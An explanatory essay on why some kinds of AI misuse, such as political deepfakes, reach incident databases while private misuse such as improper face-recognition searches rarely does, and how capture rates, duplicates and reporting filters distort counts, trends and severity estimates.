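# Which AI misuses leave public traces, and how that skews incident evidence

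## Kinds of AI misuse and who is left with a record of them

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system in a way that harms other people or is meant to. It includes faked videos of politicians, cloned voices in phone scams, sexual images made from a stranger's photograph, and face-recognition searches for a person without a legitimate reason. Researchers, journalists and governments keep lists of such events and use them to judge which dangers are growing, but the lists include only what somebody noticed and reported. The chance of being listed differs greatly between kinds of misuse, because some are meant to attract attention and others work only while nobody but the user sees them. These differences may have little to do with how common or harmful each kind is.

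In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account named RTÉ News AI posted a fake news bulletin in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw and a fake correspondent declared the vote cancelled. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported that the video received almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares in the almost 12 hours before Meta, Facebook's owner, removed it. An election official later told a parliamentary committee that his office had spotted the video within minutes, according to RTÉ, the real broadcaster. Connolly complained to regulators, and the press immediately covered the story. *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists more than two dozen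 articles about it.

The other case comes from Evansville, Indiana. Clearview AI sells police forces a program that matches a photograph of a face against billions of images from the internet. An Evansville officer used it to look people up for personal reasons, and entered a real case number to disguise the searches. According to Smalley's *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons*, the department found out because it checked who was using the software while negotiating a subscription renewal. One officer had made far more searches than that officer's work output could explain. American City & County's *Evansville police to add safeguards after officer’s ‘misuse’ of AI software* (2024) dates the audit to March and the public announcement to 12 June. The people whose faces were searched had no sign of it. Without the renewal, the only record might well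 have been a log that nobody was reading.

### From the request to the harm

Tracing one misuse from start to finish helps show who could have seen it at each point. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024) describes a fraud in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with scammers who used AI to impersonate several of the worker's colleagues.

Such a fraud begins when somebody tells a program to imitate certain faces and voices. If the program runs on the servers of a provider (a company that runs an AI model for others and can see how they use it), the provider may have a log of the request, even if nobody there looks at it. The scammers could also have downloaded an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run. The request then stays on their own computer, and the model's developer doesn't learn of it.

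The makers then produce the fake footage, which at first only they have. The only other person who sees it is the employee, who is fooled and remembers an ordinary meeting with colleagues. No one has a strong reason to ask whether the people on the call were real until the money leaves the account, which is when the harm occurs. Even then, the firm can go to the police or quietly absorb the loss.

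*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses the term "chain of harm" for the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the damage. People who compile incidents mostly learn of them at the end of that chain, after a victim has complained. The Evansville searches led to no such complaint, because only the officer who requested them saw the output, and the people searched experienced nothing that would alert them to the intrusion. The only evidence was at the beginning of the chain, in the usage records.

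### Three classes of misuse

The natural way to sort misuse here is by who sees the product. In *broadcast misuse*, the user publishes the product to strangers, as with a political deepfake (a synthetic video, image or recording of a real person) or a spam site. In *targeted misuse*, the product reaches a chosen victim but not the public, as in the $25 million video call. In *privately consumed misuse*, only the user or the user's organisation sees the product, as with a surveillance report or advice on how to carry out an attack.

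Broadcast material is easy to count because anyone can look at it. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) put the number of identified AI-made commercials at more than 200. *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (eNCA, 2026) describes one of them, a realistic video of a Senate candidate laughing at cards that celebrate the attacks of 11 September. Many of the commercials may be ordinary advertising rather than misuse, but outsiders can watch them and debate that, which they cannot do with improper face searches.

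The table sets out ten examples. The record holder is whoever is left with evidence of the misuse.

| Example | Class | Record holder | Event that would make it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfake | Broadcast | The public; the platform that carries it | Publication itself |
| Spam site or content farm | Broadcast | The public; search engines and advertisers | Publication, plus someone recognising the text as machine-made |
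| Phishing email written with AI | Targeted | The recipient; the provider, if the sender used one | A recipient's report, or a provider's account of the sender |
| Voice-clone fraud | Targeted | The victim; often a bank | A complaint, a prosecution or a press interview |
| Sexual image of a real person, kept private | Privately consumed | The user; the operator of the app | Sharing, a leak from the app, or a search of the user's device |
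| Surveillance of a person | Privately consumed | The institution; the software vendor | An audit, a court case or a leak |
| Censorship tooling, such as a program that finds posts to delete | Privately consumed | The institution; the provider, if there is one | A leak, a defector or a provider's report |
| Attack planning | Privately consumed | The provider, if there is one; the user's devices | An attack or arrest, followed by a search of the devices |
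| Advice that harms the person asking (not misuse) | Seen only by the user | The user; the provider | An injury or death, then a lawsuit or a family's account |
| Local use of an open-weight model | Depends on the product | Nobody but the user, until the product leaves the machine | Publication, a victim's complaint or seizure of the computer |

The entries for censorship tooling, attack planning and local open-weight use are inferred from where the data must be held. They are not evidence of how often these uses occur.

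Existing typologies cover the upper rows better than the lower ones. Marchal and colleagues distinguish ten tactics that exploit what generative AI can do, including impersonation, fake personas, falsified evidence and sexual imagery. None of the ten covers surveillance or seeking advice on how to hurt somebody. This is partly because they study only systems that generate text, images, audio or video, which excludes face search. The rest of the gap probably comes from their data, 191 cases drawn from media reports, and they acknowledge that covert operations may be under-reported.

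### How a case changes class

A product's class can change, because the classes describe where it is at a given moment. Someone who makes a nude image of a classmate and keeps it has left a trace only on a phone and perhaps on an app's server. Once that person sends it round the school, there are dozens of witnesses. Marchal and colleagues repeatedly found pupils creating and sharing such images to bully other pupils. An incident list that picks up these cases when the images are shared will tend to date the misuse from the sharing, and will miss every image that nobody passed on.

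Misuse of surveillance tools can also become public when someone checks the logs. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* recounts how a Milwaukee officer's alleged tracking of a partner came to light only after the people he had looked up found their own number plates on a website of published audit data. He has pleaded not guilty (The Marshall Project, 2026).

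Other operations fall into two classes at once. A propaganda campaign produces posts that strangers read, along with target lists, drafts and progress reports to its funders that strangers don't see. Researchers who collect the posts can measure the campaign's output and reach while knowing almost nothing about its planning. A provider whose model wrote the internal reports may know about the planning but almost nothing about the output and reach.

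### Seeing the product without seeing the AI

People can see a misuse without knowing that AI was involved. Phishing is the standard example. The recipient of a phishing email can read the whole message but usually cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. Hoffmann cites reports from Microsoft and OpenAI that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing and for tricking targets in other ways. The targets could see the messages, but it was the companies that connected them to a model.

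*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a filter separate from detection. Somebody has to detect the harm, and somebody has to recognise AI's role in it. When a phishing email empties a bank account, the harm is easy to detect, but AI's role may go unrecognised, and the case then enters the statistics as ordinary fraud. Surveillance has the reverse problem. Hardly anyone sees the Evansville searches, but anyone who does knows immediately that AI was involved, because the log belongs to a face-recognition system.

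Deepfakes reach a large audience and are often easy to prove false, which partly explains their prominence. Connolly, for example, only had to say that she was still running.

### Misuse, incidents and hazards

Definitions of misuse differ. Marchal and colleagues define it as deliberate use of generative AI to assist or carry out actions that may cause harm, and they include attacks on the AI systems themselves. They exclude accidents and malfunctions. Hoffmann limits the term to use that goes against the developer's intentions, and so puts "nudify" apps, which are made to undress people in photographs, in a separate category called harm by design. Hoffmann concedes that outsiders can find the two hard to distinguish, because they generally cannot tell which model a harmful system runs on. A person who uses such an app on a classmate is deliberately harming someone, so it makes sense to count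 the act as misuse whatever the developer intended. The developer's intentions still affect the record, because a provider that objects to what its customers are doing has some reason to report it, while the operator of a nudify app has none.

The public databases count incidents, a category broader than misuse in some ways and narrower in others. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteer submissions and is built mainly from news reports. Its rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption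 of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such a harm a *hazard*. The nearest term in the AI Incident Database is "issue", a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

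These definitions do not exclude privately consumed misuse. Atherton and McGregor name surveillance among the malicious uses that can qualify, and improper face searches would fit the OECD's clause on rights. But the evidence required for an entry makes private misuse hard to record. The AI Incident Database accepts publicly documented allegations about a specific event, and for synthetic media its editors look for real-world use or distribution tied to harm or near harm. A sexual image that its maker never shows to anyone would probably fail that test, although Marchal and colleagues treat making such an image as a misuse tactic in its own right. In the Irish case, the OECD said it called the harm real because the video had spread publicly and had prompted a formal complaint. The publicity was evidence of the harm and also how the monitor found it.

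The near-harm rule has a similar effect. Under Atherton and McGregor's guidance, an event is a near harm only if something external prevented the damage, and a built-in safeguard that works as designed usually does not count. So it seems that a chatbot's refusal to help plan a poisoning would not be recorded as an incident, however serious the person asking was.

Wide publicity does not guarantee an entry either. Atherton and McGregor exclude political fakes that are merely misleading or offensive, and ask for a documented adverse consequence. When misuse is broadcast, an editor can at least examine the case and decide whether it qualifies.

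### Advice that harms others and advice that harms the asker

Asking a chatbot how to injure somebody else is misuse if the purpose is to do it. If a person in distress asks a chatbot for help and the answer makes things worse, that is not misuse under the definition of Marchal and colleagues, because nobody is using the system to cause harm. Any fault lies in how the system responded.

The databases record both misuse and product failure. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve were about individual people, and the rest were reports of safety tests and stories that combined many cases. Anyone who counts "harmful chatbot advice" in such a database without separating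 misuse from product failure will mostly be counting one and calling it the other.

Kinds of misuse also differ in how they come to light. When a chatbot's answers contribute to a death, the conversation may survive on the dead person's phone, and the family has good reason to show it to a lawyer or a reporter. Most such conversations don't have so visible a result, and Mengesha and colleagues describe the harm as often too private or personal for anyone to report. Still, some of the people who hold the record want it known. Someone who asked a chatbot how to poison a relative wants to keep the record hidden, and nobody else can disclose it unless the provider reviews the conversation or the police seize the phone.

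## How unequal visibility distorts counts, trends and severity

Even after the police seize that phone, the conversation may never reach a public database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Somebody has to notice the harm and recognise AI's part in it. A record has to exist, survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

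The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly passed the detection filter within minutes, and the Evansville face searches nearly failed there.

### From events to records

Write N for the number of cases that really happened and O for the number that the database can be expected to hold. Then

O = N × p

where p is the capture probability, the chance that any one case ends up in the count. It is the product of the chances of passing each filter, with each chance worked out among the cases that got through the filters before it. Multiplication makes p small very quickly. Six filters that each pass 60% of cases leave fewer than 5% at the end.

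Nobody has measured these chances for AI misuse. The figures below are invented, and their only purpose is to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Filter | What has to happen | Broadcast misuse (invented) | Privately consumed misuse (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone besides the user can notice the harm | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's part in it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
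| Recording | A record exists and survives | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All six | | about 0.05 | about 0.0005 |

In this example, a broadcast case is a hundred times more likely to reach the database than a private one, mostly because it is more likely to be detected. Private cases are more likely to be attributed, as with face-search logs, but that difference is much smaller. The database's editors control only the last two filters. If they found every report and accepted every event, records of both kinds of misuse would almost triple, and private misuse would be just as under-represented as before.

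Disclosure deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because whoever holds a record often has a reason to keep it quiet. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* points to this conflict of interest in official death statistics, where the state responsible for the violence also reports it. Companies behave much the same way with AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public databases and compared the incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2%. Mengesha and colleagues give terrorism-related incidents only a moderate chance of inclusion, because governments suppress them on national security grounds.

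A case can also pass the attribution filter when its record names no organisation that provided or deployed the AI system. Of the merged incidents of Allmendinger and colleagues, 3,828 (43%) are misuse, and 1,706 of those name neither a provider nor a deployer. Some of these are the work of private individuals, whom the study's definition of a deployer excludes. But a case with no named provider is hard to check against any provider's logs.

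### Shares and severity

Suppose that 10,000 cases of broadcast misuse and 100,000 cases of private misuse happen in one year (again, these numbers are invented). The database receives 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 broadcast records and 100,000 × 0.0005 = 50 private ones. Private misuse makes up 91% of the cases but only 9% of the records. A ministry that divided its budget according to the records would spend ten times as much on broadcast misuse as on private misuse, even though private cases are ten times as common.

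Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examine 962 entries from the AI Incident Database in *From Incidents to Insights* and accept that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. They use the entries mainly to study how companies, victims and lawmakers respond once an incident is known. This seems sensible because it does not require the entries to be typical.

The records can also be misleading about how severe each kind of misuse is. Suppose private misuse comes to light only when somebody dies. In the invented year, 100 of the 100,000 private cases (0.1%) are fatal, and half of those are reported. The database again gains 50 private records, but now every one describes a death. Anyone reading them would conclude that private misuse is rare and almost always lethal, although in this example it is common and 99.9% of cases are not fatal.

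The recorded death total is fairly close to the real one, at 50 against 100, but the records are useless for the other 99,900 cases, which might include stalking, blackmail or non-fatal injuries.

Epidemiologists met this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of people with reported cases had died. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, pointed out that most tests went to people with symptoms or known contacts, so reported cases left out many mild infections and the true fatality rate had to be lower. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by 6 April. Manski and Molinari calculated that the rate among everyone infected was at most 8.6% and could have been as low as 0.1%.

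Similar selection affects incidents involving chatbots. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, including only those made public through credible reporting such as a lawsuit, a regulator's action or investigative journalism. In one case, a fourteen-year-old formed a relationship with a chatbot character over several months and then died by suicide. This was a product failure, not misuse, but it illustrates how the severity of an outcome affects whether an incident is recorded. Jiao and colleagues note that no single message in such an exchange has to cross a safety threshold. If the boy had lived, the same months of conversation would probably have left no public record.

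### Trends

People who distrust the totals often fall back on the trend. The reasoning is that a database which misses most cases every year can still show whether there are more of them. For two years the formula gives

O₂/O₁ = (N₂/N₁) × (p₂/p₁)

If the capture probability stays the same, p₂/p₁ equals one and drops out. Suppose private misuse in the invented example doubles to 200,000 cases. The records also double, from 50 to 100, so they show the right trend even though 99.95% of cases go unrecorded in both years. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to absolute values, provided the measurement method stays fixed.

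The argument fails if p changes. Suppose the number of private cases stays at 100,000, but a much-publicised trial prompts reporters and auditors to look harder, raising p from 0.0005 to 0.002. The number of records rises from 50 to 200 even though misuse hasn't changed. If cases instead double in a year while editors lose interest and p falls from 0.0005 to 0.0002, the number of records in the database falls by a fifth, from 50 to 40.

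For AI, p could rise or fall, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)*, a paper on insuring AI systems, gives a reason for each. When AI attracts more public attention, people report more incidents, so the count rises along with usage whether or not the technology has become more dangerous. But as AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage. The paper suggests that growing underreporting is much the stronger effect, but presents this only as a suspicion.

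One disclosure can outweigh all the other entries in a count. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the entries about chatbots and self-harm described 2 harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. Their separate estimate from usage data put the real rise at about 1.7 times. These cases are mostly product failures rather than misuse, but a misuse count would be inflated in the same way if a provider decided to publish figures on misuse.

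A stable bias also cancels out of a trend only within one kind of misuse. If private cases in the invented year doubled while broadcast misuse and both capture probabilities stayed the same, the true total would rise 91%, from 110,000 to 210,000, but the recorded total would rise only 9%, from 550 to 600. The combined trend would be badly wrong because all the growth was in private cases, which the database rarely captures. This is a good reason to be wary of any chart that counts all "AI incidents" together.

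Delay also makes the count for the latest year too low when incidents are sorted by when they happened. In incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the date in the database came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of them the gap was more than 485 days. The delay is probably longer for misuse that becomes public only through an audit or a court case.

Small counts are also noisy. If chance alone decides which of the private cases surface, a category that averages 50 records a year will usually have between 36 and 64 in any given year. A rise from 50 to 60 would therefore not show that anything had changed.

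### An empty record

Sometimes a database holds no cases of a given kind. If N cases occurred and each had the same independent chance p of being recorded, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest number of cases that is still compatible with an empty record at the usual 95% level:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For the hypothetical private misuse, p is 0.0005 and N is about 6,000. By the ordinary statistical standard, an empty database would not rule out that 6,000 people were stalked or blackmailed in a year. For broadcast misuse, p is 0.05 and N is 58. So if no political deepfakes were recorded in a country's election, there were probably few or none. An empty record on attack planning is much weaker evidence that few or no cases occurred.

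Dividing three by p, the capture probability, gives roughly the largest number of cases compatible with an empty record. The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. If p were 0.00005 for private misuse, an empty record would be compatible with about 60,000 cases. The formula also assumes that cases come to light one at a time, but a leaked police log might expose hundreds of improper searches at once, or none if the leak never happens. When cases surface in batches, an empty record is even weaker evidence that misuse is rare.

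### Capture–recapture

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a set of lists has missed. It began with animals. A biologist nets some fish, marks them, puts them back and nets again. If few of the fish in the second net carry a mark, the lake must hold many more than the biologist has caught. With two lists of people or events in place of two nets, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of cases on both.

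Suppose a bank has a list of 40 voice-clone frauds and the police have a list of 30, with 12 frauds on both. The bank's list contains 12 of the 30 frauds on the police list, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all frauds, the total must be 100. The two lists together hold 58 different frauds, so 42 are on neither.

*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to people killed by American police in 2015. It compared an official list, drawn from death certificates, with one that *The Guardian* compiled from news reports. The newspaper's list had 1,086 deaths and the official list had 523. Of these, 487 were on both lists, 599 were only on the newspaper's and 36 were only on the official one. The simple formula gives 1,086 × 523 / 487, or about 1,166 deaths, the same total as the paper's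 more elaborate model. About 44 deaths were therefore on neither list. The newspaper had found 93% of the estimated total and the government 45%.

The method depends on the lists being independent, meaning that a case's presence on one doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Feldman and colleagues doubted that their own lists were independent, because journalists and coroners both rely on what the police tell them. When the same cases tend to appear on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. In the voice-clone example, suppose the bank and the police hear of frauds largely through the same hotline, so that 24 cases are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 50. The two lists together contain 46 different frauds, so only four appear to have been missed, when the true total may still be 100.

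Severity can create this kind of dependence even when neither list draws on the other. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys (2020)* gives the example of a cancer registry that compares death certificates with hospital discharge records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. If two AI databases picked up private misuse only through deaths, they would agree closely, but that agreement would not show that they were complete.

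Adding a third list is the standard advice, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends it, because with only two lists there is no way to check whether they are independent. But estimates from three lists can still be unreliable. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examined treatment, arrest and probation records covering 192,551 people in England with serious drug problems. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly and put the total at 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual rule for choosing between models picked the highest, which would mean 2.7% of all adults aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack cocaine, a figure experts considered infeasible.

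The problem was that the services referred people to one another. Jones and colleagues compare this to setting aside some of the first catch and adding it to the second. Those fish were never recaptured, so they provide no information about how many fish are in the lake.

AI incident databases have the same weakness. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases, they joined records that shared a news article's web address or an AI Incident Database identifier. Such a match may well mean that two editors read the same article, or that one took the case from the other. They also told the language model that did the later matching to keep records apart when unsure, reasoning that a duplicate does less damage than an erased incident. That is reasonable for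 a merged list, but in capture–recapture each missed match lowers m and raises the estimate, whereas matches that result from shared sourcing raise m and lower the estimate.

An even more basic problem is that some cases have almost no chance of appearing on any list. If two completely independent databases covered the invented year, each with the capture probabilities from the table, each would hold 550 records. About 25 broadcast cases would appear in both (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05), but effectively no private cases would, since their expected number is 0.025. The formula would then give 550 × 550 / 25, or 12,100 cases, when the true number is 110,000. Even with no fault in the lists, the method would miss 89% of the cases because the overlap consists of cases that are easy to capture. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity (2024)* warns that assuming equal chances of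 capture can bias an estimate in arbitrary ways. Estimating private misuse separately would not help, because with no overlap the formula requires dividing by zero.

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only the number of cases whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold. For AI misuse, this would mean estimating the number of broadcast cases and stating that the figure excludes most private ones.

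### Bounds

The other remedy is to estimate a range instead of a single number. The economist Charles Manski developed methods for finding the full range of answers compatible with the data, under assumptions weak enough that few people would dispute them. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, consider such methods directly applicable to AI incident databases.

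Manski and Molinari's work on COVID-19 shows how little can be inferred about a population's infection rate from test results alone when few people have been tested. The overall rate combines the rates among tested and untested people. On 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. If nothing is known about the other 99.5%, anywhere from none to all of them might be infected, so the range of possible rates for the whole population is at least 99.5 percentage points wide.

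Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were infected at no higher a rate than tested people, which was plausible given who could get a test. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. These assumptions narrowed the range for Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%, still too wide to be much use to a hospital planner. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests (2020)* used a different restriction on the direction of selection in testing and obtained considerably tighter limits, enough to rule out a flu-like fatality rate early in the pandemic.

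In the invented example, the 50 records of private misuse show only that at least 50 cases occurred, provided that the records are accurate and contain no duplicates. Suppose an analyst knows that the capture probability for broadcast misuse is 0.05 and assumes that private misuse is no easier to spot. Leaving chance variation aside, there must then be at least about 1,000 private cases (50 / 0.05). An upper limit requires other information, such as the number of people with access to the tools. If that number is two million and each person is counted at most once, there can be at most two million cases. The private share of all misuse then lies between 9% and more than 99%, a range that includes the true figure of 91% but rules out few other estimates.

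Mengesha and colleagues would make no estimate here, because they abstain when experts' plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude, and this one covers more than three. Someone choosing between budgets is better off knowing that the matter can't be settled from the records than trusting the 9%.

### Hidden does not mean common

A small number of public records doesn't show whether private misuse is rare or enormous. The count determines only the product of the number of cases, N, and the probability of capturing each one, p. Fifty records could come from 100,000 cases with a capture probability of 0.0005, or from 1,000 cases with a capture probability of 0.05. The 100,000 private cases in the example are a made-up figure, not an estimate.

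An empty database is, if anything, weak evidence that few cases occurred. If each case has a 0.0005 probability of being recorded, an empty database is twenty times as likely if there were no cases as if there were 6,000. It barely helps distinguish zero cases from a hundred, but it is never evidence for a larger number over a smaller one.

Real undercounts also vary widely in size. The American death certificates missed more than half of the people killed by police, but Feldman and colleagues estimated that under 4% of the total deaths were missing from both lists. Improper face searches are unlikely to be as well documented, since a killing leaves a body and usually a family. Still, the example shows that a badly recorded harm need not be mostly unseen. The English drug figures show that a correction for hidden cases can overshoot as easily as a raw count can fall short.

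A belief in a large hidden total should rest on evidence from the records themselves. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 facial recognition searches at random from a police log and checks the reason for each. If all are legitimate, and the auditor would have recognised an improper search, the rate of misuse in that log is very likely below 0.1%. If 60 are improper, the rate is around 2%, so a log of a million searches would contain roughly 20,000 improper ones, whether or not any had been reported in the news.

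## What news-based incident databases record

Outsiders can rarely sample a police log like that, so most public claims about AI misuse rest on news stories. Three databases collect these stories: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). They differ in how they choose stories and how they separate one incident from the next.

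### Volunteers, editors and software

Mengesha and colleagues found in 2026 that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 (84%) of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some set keyword alerts or use machine translation to cover foreign news. The database therefore depends heavily on what these 123 people read, as well as on what journalists decide to write.

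Because so few people are involved, the count can change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found a dip in reports for 2022 and attributed it to a limitation in data collection, not a real decline in incidents. A reader unaware of this limitation could conclude from the chart that AI became safer in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

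A human editor then decides whether a submission describes a new incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors normally add a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response to the existing entry as a further report. They don't investigate whether an allegation is true, but they try to word the entry so that readers can tell allegation from established fact.

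*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported about 750 incidents in the database. Two years later, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460, roughly double. By September 2026 the incident numbers on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697. The actual total is somewhat lower, because editors retire a number whenever they merge two entries.

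The OECD's monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the time of the same count. Software selects the entries. According to the OECD, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. The monitor retrieves the groups with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then repeat these steps on the individual articles, and an event counts as a hazard if most of its articles do. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, with a preference for each country's higher-ranked outlets. The OECD's description gives a daily total of around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and around 30 in another, so it's a poor basis for calculating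 a rate.

AIAAIC works more like the AI Incident Database, with manual submission and review. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, quote AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which requires a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Read literally, this definition means the Evansville face searches became an incident only when the police department announced them.

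### One event, several entries

The OECD's monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that anything published later is likely to end up as a separate event. This suits a plane crash better than a crime. If the victim of a voice-clone fraud talks to a newspaper in March, the police arrest a suspect in June and the trial opens in November, the monitor could record one fraud as three.

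To limit duplicates, the software compares the summary of each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones before creating it, and a language model decides whether any of them belong together. Many duplicates still get through. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 on American chatbot conversations about self-harm, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and stories about general patterns. Independent checking is also laborious, because the monitor lets users download at most 100 results at a time, whereas the AI Incident Database offers its whole collection.

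Duplicate entries are probably more common for some kinds of misuse than for others. A case gets extra entries when reporters keep returning to it, often because of a famous victim or a long trial. A deepfake of a presidential candidate can generate follow-up stories for months, while an improper face search that ends in a quiet resignation may get one story or none. Publicly visible misuse already gets more entries than other misuse, and double-counting would widen that gap.

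The opposite error also occurs, when one entry covers many cases. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is a single entry about Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that the company, which makes the Claude models, had banned over a year for cyber misuse. A simple count of entries gives it the same weight as an entry about one fake advertisement.

Human editors also have trouble deciding where one incident ends and another begins. Paeth and colleagues describe Russian disinformation campaigns that run for years across several countries and that journalists tend to cover as one continuing story. The database has one entry for an alleged campaign in Latin America and another for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because that video had enough coverage of its own. Atherton and McGregor allow separate entries for a campaign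 and the events within it when both are useful. This overlap is reasonable in a reference work, but anyone adding up the entries will count some events twice.

The OECD monitor's counts are also harder to compare over time because it switched from older machine-learning techniques to its present method in November 2024. The OECD is reclassifying the earlier entries, but until it finishes, a chart that spans that date mixes counts from two methods.

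### What researchers have found in the news

Marchal and colleagues studied 191 cases from reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the cases with a commercial-style monitoring tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and with their own keyword search. Impersonation was the most common tactic. The most common goal was influencing public opinion (about 27%), followed by making money (21%) and fraud (18%). Cyberattacks made up about 1%, and surveillance does not appear on the list of goals.

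Marchal and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of cases, but they are shares of the 249 tactics in the underlying table. There are more tactics than cases because a fraudster who used both an impersonation and a forged document counts twice. The 1% for cyberattacks is three tactics, which means two or three cases. Another 15% of the total is research, mostly demonstrations by people testing AI systems for weaknesses.

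Marchal and colleagues offer two explanations for why impersonation and fakery dominate. These misuses may be common because photographs and recordings of people are widely available online, or they may attract more media attention than others. They can't separate these explanations with their data. They found only two real cases, outside research, of attacks on AI systems themselves, such as jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety restrictions), but they note that such attacks, like covert misuse in general, may well go unreported.

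Li and colleagues used the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and left out the OECD's monitor because it selects incidents automatically and uses a broader definition. Two researchers picked out 499 incidents involving generative AI and coded them by hand, resolving disagreements by discussion. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them (40%), more than any other cause. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic video.

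That last result is partly to be expected, since people who appear in a fake video have every reason to complain. But selection can't be the whole explanation. Velázquez and colleagues also used public reports, but their 639 incidents covered AI of every kind, and most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues discuss this analysis and conclude that generative AI really does cause harm in a different way.

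For systems that produce images, audio or video, malicious use was the leading cause of incidents. For systems that produce text, the largest group with 219 incidents, false statements by the model were prominent instead. People may misuse text generators less, but it seems at least as likely that the misuse is harder to recognise, as with phishing emails. Li and colleagues suspect that the press over-reports deepfakes and that concealed use of AI at work or in universities rarely reaches the databases.

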